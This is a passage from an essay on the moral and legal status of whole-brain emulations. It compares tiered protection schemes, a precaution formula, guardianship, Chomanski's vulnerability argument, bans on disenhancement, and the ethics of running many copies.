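The framework also combines the features into stages from 0 to 4. Stage 1 requires little more than documentation and avoiding gratuitous harm. Stage 2 adds ethical review and welfare monitoring, Stage 3 adds consent to modifications and protection of continuity, and Stage 4 brings full precautions. One way to work out the stage is to add up the thresholds a being has reached, so that two features at Threshold 2 put it at Stage 3. The other is a nested method, in which each stage depends on the one below. To reach Stage 1, a being needs evidence of experience. Stage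 2 also requires evidence that it is aware of its own thinking, and Stage 3 adds a life story and goals.

Mikeda hasn't rated any emulations, so the ratings below are only illustrations. They rest on the framework's assumption that running the right computation is enough for consciousness.

| Case | Experience | Feelings | Self-awareness | Life story | Goals | Stage by counting | Stage by nesting |
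|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patch of cortex | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: damaged adult | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C and D: newborns, at first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E: mouse | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| F: enhanced pig | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 or 4 |

Case A reaches Stage 1 because visual cortex contains feedback loops, which the framework treats as some evidence of experience. The Stage 1 duties are light, so this does no harm. Case E's result is more troubling because the same mouse is at Stage 3 by one method and Stage 1 by the other. At Stage 3, the laboratory would need the mouse's consent. At Stage 1, it might not even have to monitor the mouse's welfare. That follows from the nested view that nothing really feels good or bad to a being that isn't aware of its own processing, which few people who have seen a mouse in pain would accept.

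The newborns rank low because evidence about newborn minds is scarce. Under counting, Case D starts two stages below the mouse, although it may become a person. Under nesting, Case B ranks slightly above the mouse because its wiring once supported self-awareness and may still. That advantage depends on evidence about its mind, not on a preference for human beings.

The stages are also difficult to apply consistently. Mikeda puts OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks on its user's computer, at Stage 1. But Mikeda also places it at Threshold 1 for self-awareness and for a life story, and says its pursuit of goals is approaching Threshold 2. That seems to put three features at Threshold 1, which is Stage 2 under the paper's counting rule. Mikeda says the thresholds are provisional and neither method is fully worked out.

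The separate duties for each feature are more useful than the stages. Because Case E shows evidence of feeling, its laboratory would have to minimise its bad states, but nobody would have to ask for its consent. The framework also gives evidence more weight when nobody designed the system to produce it. If a pig began to talk about its future after engineers enlarged its cortex, that would be better evidence than if they had trained it to do so.

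### The cases side by side

| Rule | A: patch of cortex | B: damaged adult | C: newborn that can't learn | D: newborn that can learn | E: mouse | F: enhanced pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human origin | Rights | Rights | Rights | Rights | Welfare code | Rights only if it has human circuits |
| Capacities | Nothing | Welfare code | Welfare code | Welfare code, then rights | Welfare code | Rights if it passes |
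| Prospects | Nothing | Rights if repairable | Rights if someone can enable learning | Rights | Welfare code | Rights |
| Mind of the original | Unclear | Rights, by comparison with a patient | Rights | Rights | Welfare code | Unclear |
| No unclear cases | May be created | Not to be created | Not to be created | Not to be created | Not to be created | Not to be created |
| Evidence tiers | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Lowest tier | Lowest tier, rising | Low or middle tier | High or top tier |

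No single rule reliably gives rights to all of Cases B, C, D and F. The human-origin rule protects the three human copies but can leave out a pig able to object, while the capacity rule protects the pig but leaves out the human copies. Giving all four rights requires combining rules. The policy of avoiding unclear cases can be combined with any of the others, because it applies before an emulation exists and they apply afterwards.

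### The arithmetic of precaution

Several of these rules favour caution, but they don't settle how likely it must be that an emulation deserves a protection before anyone has to provide it. Let *p* be that probability, *H* the harm of wrongly withholding the protection, and *C* the cost of wrongly granting it. Withholding has an expected cost of *p* · *H*, and granting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) · *C*. Protecting is better when the first is larger, which is when

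*p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*)

The numbers in this example of two protections for Case B are invented. Silencing its pain circuits during a test takes almost no resources, so let *C* = 1 and *H* = 500. The threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2 per cent. Running Case B without pause takes up a large computer that others need, and pausing it is less harmful than pain, so let *C* = 300 and *H* = 100. The threshold is 300/400, or 75 per cent. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Case B deserves both protections should silence the pain circuits but need not keep Case B running without pause.

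This is the earlier formula for Case F in another form, with the benefits of the experiment already subtracted from *H*.

This formula can show what a proposed threshold assumes. Mikeda reports that Jeff Sebo and Robert Long consider a probability of around 1 in 1,000 enough for moral consideration when the potential harm is severe. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 makes sense under the formula only if wrongly withholding protection is 999 times as bad as wrongly granting it. That ratio is plausible for pain relief that takes one line of code, but much less plausible for a ban on research that could help thousands of patients.

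Żuradzki objects that over-protection is also a serious error. He sets out four outcomes, depending on whether a committee allows the research and whether the research subjects really have a higher status, and complains that many writers consider only the error of wrongly allowing it. The formula meets this objection in principle because it includes both errors. In practice, campaigners and companies can't measure *H* or *C*, so a campaigner can choose a large *H* and a company can choose a large *C*.

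The probability is also hard to estimate because it combines doubt about the facts with doubt about what gives a being moral status. If there is a 30 per cent chance that Case F understands its own future, and a 50 per cent chance that such understanding gives it a right to refuse experiments, then *p* is 15 per cent. Better tests can make the first figure more accurate, but the second depends on a moral judgement that experiments can't settle.

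For simplicity, Żuradzki leaves out a third option, which is to limit the research without banning it. This option matters most for emulations, because a laboratory can often remove the pain and still run the experiment. In another commentary, Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning argue that doubts about whether lab-grown brain tissue is sentient shouldn't block "proportionate measures" to protect it. Under the formula, a small probability of sentience is enough to justify a measure that burdens research only slightly, and the probability needed rises with the burden.

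Copying further strengthens the case for measures that take little effort. An engineer who silences the pain circuits in a saved model does the work once, however many copies people later run. With a thousand copies, *H* rises to 500,000 in the first example, while *C* stays at 1. Protections that use up resources for every copy don't get easier to justify in this way, because the resources they need also grow with the number of copies.

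### A shared minimum

The low threshold for protections that are easy to provide suggests a hybrid system. Every emulation that may be sentient would receive the same basic protection, with rights added where there is stronger evidence or further reason. The basic protection could consist of rules against severe suffering and careless deletion. It would cover Cases B to F, but would cover Case A only if its makers added the regions that might enable it to suffer.

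Bostrom and Shulman suggest something close to the first rule. Insofar as a neutral point between good and bad lives makes sense, they think digital minds should spend nearly all their time above it and none far below it. They would allow some limited harms where similar treatment of humans or animals is permissible, but they expect such harms to be justified less often for digital minds, because designers can often reach the same goals without suffering. An absolute ban would limit research on severe pain itself, though researchers could still study the circuits in isolation or stop a run before the pain became severe.

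The second rule needs more care because people can object to deletion for different reasons. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the law should treat deleting the last copy of an emulated human as murder, whether or not the emulation is conscious, because society loses a unique store of knowledge and experiences. This avoids the dispute about consciousness, but it gives little protection to Cases B and D. Case D knows almost nothing on its first day, and Case B may have lost most of what its donor knew. Society would lose little information if either were deleted, even though the emulation itself might lose a great deal.

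A ban on *careless* deletion has a different purpose, which is to let people restore an emulation if they later discover they were wrong about it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend permanently storing the final state of each of the most advanced AI systems when it stops running, or at least enough information to reconstruct it. They suggest that spending about 0.1 per cent of the budget on this may be reasonable. A laboratory that spends $10 million on running copies of Case E would then set aside $10,000 for storage. This keeps a mistake reversible, but it doesn't give the mouse a right to go on living, since the laboratory can still stop it whenever it likes.

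An emulation could gain rights above the minimum either by having a human origin and enough of a brain to be sentient, or by passing a test of capacities. Cases B, C and D would qualify by the first route, and Case F would qualify by the second if it passed. Case E would keep the minimum and an ordinary welfare code. Having two routes also closes the loopholes that each rule has alone, because a company couldn't remove Case B's rights by damaging it or deny Case F's because it is a pig. The prospect of becoming a person would add a claim to repair or upbringing, but wouldn't decide who had rights.

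The main weakness of this combination is that it still favours human origin. The duplicate of Case B that began as a mouse emulation would have only the protection of the minimum and a welfare code, even if it felt exactly what Case B feels. A legislature could extend the first route to exact duplicates of human emulations, though someone would have to prove the match. Without that extension, the minimum would at least protect the duplicate from severe pain. The remaining unfairness has to be weighed against the risk of subjecting Case B and the newborns to tests they would fail.

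The minimum requires silencing pain circuits and keeping a small file, which would waste very little even if most early emulations feel nothing. The objection that this is too generous would be serious if the minimum also guaranteed running time or banned all research.

It is harder to say what counts as severe suffering in software. For faithful copies, laboratories can start with the patterns of brain activity that accompany severe pain in the living species. Those patterns are less reliable for Case B, because damage may have changed what they indicate, and for Case F, because its makers rewired it. But the laboratory can also ask Case F whether it is suffering and how badly.

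## How would a graded system work, and how could it fail?

A system with a shared minimum of protection and further rights above it needs people to run it. They have to classify each emulation, check on it as it changes, act for those that can't act for themselves and keep count of the copies. Some of these people will be careless and others will have something to gain, so the system can't rely on their goodwill.

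### From the first run to deletion

An emulation should be classified before its first run, because it may be able to suffer as soon as it starts. The developer would submit records of the scan's source, the donor's consent, the brain regions in the model and every edit. These records are enough to classify the human copies in Cases B, C and D and the ordinary mouse in Case E. The enhanced pig in Case F has to run before anyone can test what it understands, so it should have provisional rights during the tests.

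*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that it is easier to tell which systems look as if they have moral status than which ones actually do. A graded system should therefore give more weight to scan records and brain activity than to an emulation's face or conversation.

Each emulation with rights would also need a guardian. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) contrasts an owner with a guardian, who owes a duty of loyalty to a ward and represents it in legal matters. A company may own the computer that runs Case B, the damaged copy of an adult, but it shouldn't be Case B's guardian. Guardianship fails if the guardian disappears and leaves the emulation an "orphan", so a public office should be ready to take over.

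Some legal systems treat rivers as persons so that people can sue on their behalf. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) argues that this works because a river makes no demands. Case C, the newborn that can't learn, is similar, and its guardian would have to decide everything. Case F can refuse an experiment, so its guardian should enforce the refusal rather than substitute another judgement. The guardian and Case F would also need to be able to talk to each other, which is impractical if Case F runs very slowly. Gizmodo raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time.

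People could hurt an emulation inside a private computer without anyone noticing, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest something like the services that protect children from abuse. To protect trade secrets, an inspector could be a digital mind that sees everything, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories. But such an inspector might need a guardian of its own, so a simple program that reads activity records would be better where it is good enough.

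When a run ends, storing the final state would be enough for a mouse emulation, but deleting an emulation with rights would also need its guardian's agreement. Every copy should have its own entry in a public register, so that nobody can delete one and claim that another is the same emulation.

### Chomanski's argument about vulnerability

In *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski argued that whether anyone may create emulations depends largely on how others can be expected to treat them. He defines someone as extremely vulnerable to another person if they lack something they need to flourish, can get it only from that person, and that person is free to withhold it. He treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, which decreases if there are more independent suppliers, if the thing is less important, or if the supplier has less discretion.

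Case B scores badly on every count. It needs computing power and relief from distress, and one company can withhold both. Adults also make themselves vulnerable to friends and airline pilots, but they choose to, and their survival seldom depends on their friends. An emulation never agreed to its dependence, which may last for its whole existence.

Chomanski then imagines a device, hidden in someone's body, that can change their mood, intelligence or personality and can kill them at the press of a button. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise probably never develop, into a child with good prospects. The child will carry the device for life, and only Balthasar, the man who receives the offer, will control it. If everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires, he may accept, and nobody needs to supervise him. If people there are selfish and often enjoy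 causing pain, accepting is wrong, and inspectors wouldn't help because they would be just as cruel.

Most real people are neither saints nor sadists, and Chomanski thinks it is unclear whether Balthasar may accept in a world like ours. The more reliably institutions prevent abuse, the easier it is to justify creating the child, or an emulation. Since regulators and inspectors are also self-interested, the institutions have to give them incentives to protect emulations too.

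Chomanski therefore doubts most of the familiar options. Interest groups could capture a licensing system for creators of emulations, as critics fear they would capture one for parents. Several studies found that mandatory reporting and child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Researchers lack workable criteria for judging whether ethics boards protect the people and animals in experiments. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes most laboratory rodents, and some scholars think that officials enforce it too weakly or even that it harms animals. Sandberg has proposed giving emulated people legal protection or ownership of their hardware, but the same imperfect people would have to enforce these rights. Voters could in theory correct bad officials, but Chomanski doubts they would care enough to find out how emulations were doing.

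Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because being unable to measure whether ethics boards work doesn't show that they fail. Chomanski's own alternative relies on contracts and lawsuits, so it also depends on honest courts.

Human-like emulations could instead be protected by competition. An emulation with an income could hire a protection agency and switch to another if dissatisfied. Agencies would look for badly treated emulations because each one is a potential customer, and they might find secret laboratories by tracking energy use. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, so countries would compete for their taxes. Both ideas make an emulation less vulnerable by giving it more than one source of protection.

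For animal-like emulations, Chomanski imagines stray kittens and puppies that will die before they can experience anything as good or bad, unless a genie places them with families as pets. As before, whether to accept the genie's offer depends on how people will treat them. But an emulated cat can't easily communicate its choices, and the law probably wouldn't let it sign a contract, so agencies would have no reason to compete for it. He suggests letting other people sue on its behalf and keep some of the damages. This would reward them for finding abuse, but it would also give them a financial interest in abuse happening. He thinks companies that insure laboratories against such claims might help limit the problem.

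He admits he doesn't know how to stop countries from defining abuse narrowly to attract research. This is a bigger danger for emulations than for living animals, because a laboratory can send a mouse emulation abroad as a file. A country could reduce the danger by applying its rules to its own companies wherever they run their emulations.

### Emulations that can't earn, choose or complain

Protection agencies need customers who can earn money and choose an agency, whatever species they were copied from. Case B can do neither, although it is a copy of a human. Chomanski notes that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could sign up with an agency before their scan. Case B's donor could do this even if the copy is a different person, much as parents set up a trust for a disabled child. But the donor can't foresee every fault and won't be there to change agencies if the first one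 does nothing.

Case C has no income or earlier wishes and never will. Its parents could pay an agency, but only until their money ran out. A lawsuit might help it more. Case C could use damages only for its care and repair, so a court should order the laboratory to provide these and pay the claimant separately.

Case F might be able to earn money, but while the law treats it as property, its wages belong to its owner and it can't hire anybody. It needs legal status before it can buy protection, so competition can't replace classification. The owner might also train away its wish to leave. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) warns that companies may have strong incentives to train digital minds not to claim experiences or rights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says developers could train them to express a preference for servitude. After such training, Case F would tell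 every agency that it was happy with its owner.

Leaving is also less of an escape for software than for people. If Case F moves to another host, the old host may secretly keep a copy, and that copy hasn't escaped. Bostrom and Shulman think that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. A private agency couldn't rule out a hidden copy without a legal right to search the old host's computers.

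Lawsuits are therefore more promising than agencies for all three cases, but legislatures would have to authorise them. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) discusses the Nonhuman Rights Project's petitions for two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, which failed, as did its petition for the elephant Happy. Outsiders can't see what happens on a private server, so the guardian should be able to read the activity records and sue, and other people should be able to step in if the guardian does nothing.

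### Simplifying an emulation to avoid its protection

If rights depend on present capacities, a company could deliberately create another Case B by disabling an intact emulation's memory and language, and then experiment on it under a welfare code.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, give reasons to think that this would wrong the emulation. They describe Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers and adjusts until she is safe and useful. The engineers erase beliefs that conflict with the company's goals and undo any gain in ability beyond a set limit. Bradley and Saad call the first brainwashing and the second stunting. Doing either to a human for other people's benefit would be wrong, so the company needs to justify doing it to Emma. Improving some of her other abilities wouldn't justify it, because choosing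 which abilities she may have violates her autonomy in the same way.

Emma's company can argue that an emulation with the wrong goals might be dangerous, but a company that disables an emulation to avoid regulation doesn't have that excuse. It might claim that the emulation consented, but consent given after the edits comes from a mind the engineers have already shaped. A sound emulation could consent before the edits, though Bradley and Saad would demand strong evidence of informed consent to serious harm that mainly benefits others. Consent at one stage also doesn't guarantee consent at the next if the emulation's mind has changed drastically.

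Animals are a harder case. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* describes Paul Thompson's puzzle about blind chickens and cows that feel nothing. Such animals would suffer less on industrial farms, yet most people think it would be wrong to create them. *Valerie Racine's Commentary on "Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement"* discusses Bernard Rollin's principle, which permits such changes if the new animals are no more likely to suffer, and explains that an animal without consciousness would fall outside the class that Regan's theory protects. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, presents the argument that the leading theories of animal welfare provide no objection in principle. *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* (2018) opposes the practice, partly by comparing it with disenhancing humans and partly because of its likely effect on the relationship between farmers and their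 animals.

Cutting circuits out of a running Case F removes abilities it already has, whereas a chicken that was blind from the start never lost its sight. The law could therefore let laboratories build new mouse emulations that cannot feel pain but ban them from removing abilities from existing emulations.

Classifying human copies by their source removes the incentive to damage them. Case F also needs a rule that an emulation keeps the highest tier it has reached. The disadvantages are that some beings would keep rights they can no longer use, and that researchers couldn't study dementia by deliberately damaging a human emulation.

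A company could still keep an enhanced pig just below the threshold by undoing each gain before anyone tested it. A ban on deliberately reducing abilities would cover that too, but intent is hard to prove when accidents cause similar damage. Laboratories would have to use their edit logs to explain every loss of ability, which would slow down honest laboratories as well.

The ban also needs an exception for pain relief. Bradley and Saad think that permanently disabling Emma's pain centre would probably harm her by making her function less well. Engineers should be allowed to silence pain circuits during a test or to relieve distress, but they should restore the circuits afterwards if the emulation is better off with them.

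### Changing tier during a run

Emma's makers never decide to move her from one tier to another. She starts with settings averaged over many brains, and her processing is so disordered that it is unclear whether she is conscious. After the equivalent of several million years she is in a state like dreaming or psychosis, and after roughly another million her thinking becomes coherent. At a later stage, Bradley and Saad have her live through about 10 million years in just under two years of real time, or some 14,000 years a day.

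Reviews, like limits on running time, should follow simulated time, because an inspection every calendar year would be useless for Emma. Software should also pause a run whenever engineers add a brain region or its activity becomes more complex or coherent. False alarms would interrupt a lot of harmless research. The software could also miss suffering, because Emma's early states are unlike any that neuroscientists have studied in people.

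When the evidence is divided, the emulation should have the higher tier until someone resolves the doubt. Otherwise Case F could spend its first months of self-awareness under rules for pigs while a committee debated the results. But wrongly giving an emulation the higher tier would waste money and block useful experiments. Developers might also avoid tests that could raise an emulation's tier, so the law would have to make those tests compulsory. It would also have to let an independent panel reverse a promotion based on a faulty test.

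### Who pays the classifier?

If developers choose and pay the classifiers, a firm known for low ratings will get more work. Bradley and Saad also observe that Emma's company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself. A developer could train an emulation not to complain, and a classifier who relied on interviews could then honestly give it a low rating.

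A levy on all developers could fund the classifiers instead, and a public body could assign them at random. The guardian should be independent of both the developer and the classifier, and able to appeal against a rating. A welfare officer inside the company could not replace the guardian. Bradley and Saad think such an officer may be necessary but would be far from enough, partly because the company can't guarantee how the emulation will be treated once others are using it.

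Independent guardians would be expensive. If each can look after 50 emulations, the 9,600 incurable patients in the earlier example would need 192 guardians. Guardians paid per ward would benefit from high ratings and from keeping emulations running, even when a pause would be kinder. Fixed salaries would remove that incentive but would also reward guardians who did very little.

### Small discounts and many copies

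A legislature that doubts whether software can suffer might count an emulated mouse's pain at 95 per cent of a living mouse's. For one mouse, the difference hardly matters. But if *N* is the number of runs, *d* the discount and *h* the pain in each run, then

pain left out = *N* · *d* · *h*

With invented values of 5 per cent for *d* and 10 for *h*, the results are:

| Runs | Actual pain | Pain counted | Pain left out |
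|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 9,500,000 | 500,000 |

If a severe injury causes 1,000 units of pain, the bottom row leaves out as much pain as 500 severe injuries would cause. This assumes, as Bostrom and Shulman believe, that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one.

Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1 per cent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's would make the expected harm enormous, because she has so many copies and each runs for so long. With a million copies, the expected number of victims is 10,000. But the copies run the same program, so either nearly all of them have such interests or nearly none do. There is a 99 per cent chance of no victims and a 1 per cent chance of a million. Someone who ignores small risks may dismiss this one too quickly, though better evidence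 about one copy would improve the estimate for all of them.

A rule that ignores any pain below a certain level is worse than a small discount, because a laboratory could spread a long, painful test over thousands of short runs and report nothing. The law should instead limit the total pain in a project. *Futures with Digital Minds* notes that it may be hard to say what counts as one digital mind, but inspectors could avoid that question by adding up the simulated time spent in pain. However, a study needing many runs might reach the limit before it produced a clear result.

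Bradley and Saad also suggest a tax calculated by multiplying the strength of a system's signs of moral status by how badly its owner treats it. If the tax applied to every run, each additional copy would increase the bill. The tax would also avoid a sudden drop in protection at the edge of a tier, but owners would still save money by hiding the signs.

Protecting every copy could become expensive. *Digital Minds* quotes a warning from Shulman and Bostrom that the number of digital minds could soon grow exponentially. A developer should have to show that it can pay for the copy's guardian and upkeep before starting another copy of an emulation with rights. Large companies could meet that condition more easily than universities, so public funds might have to pay for some of the guardians.
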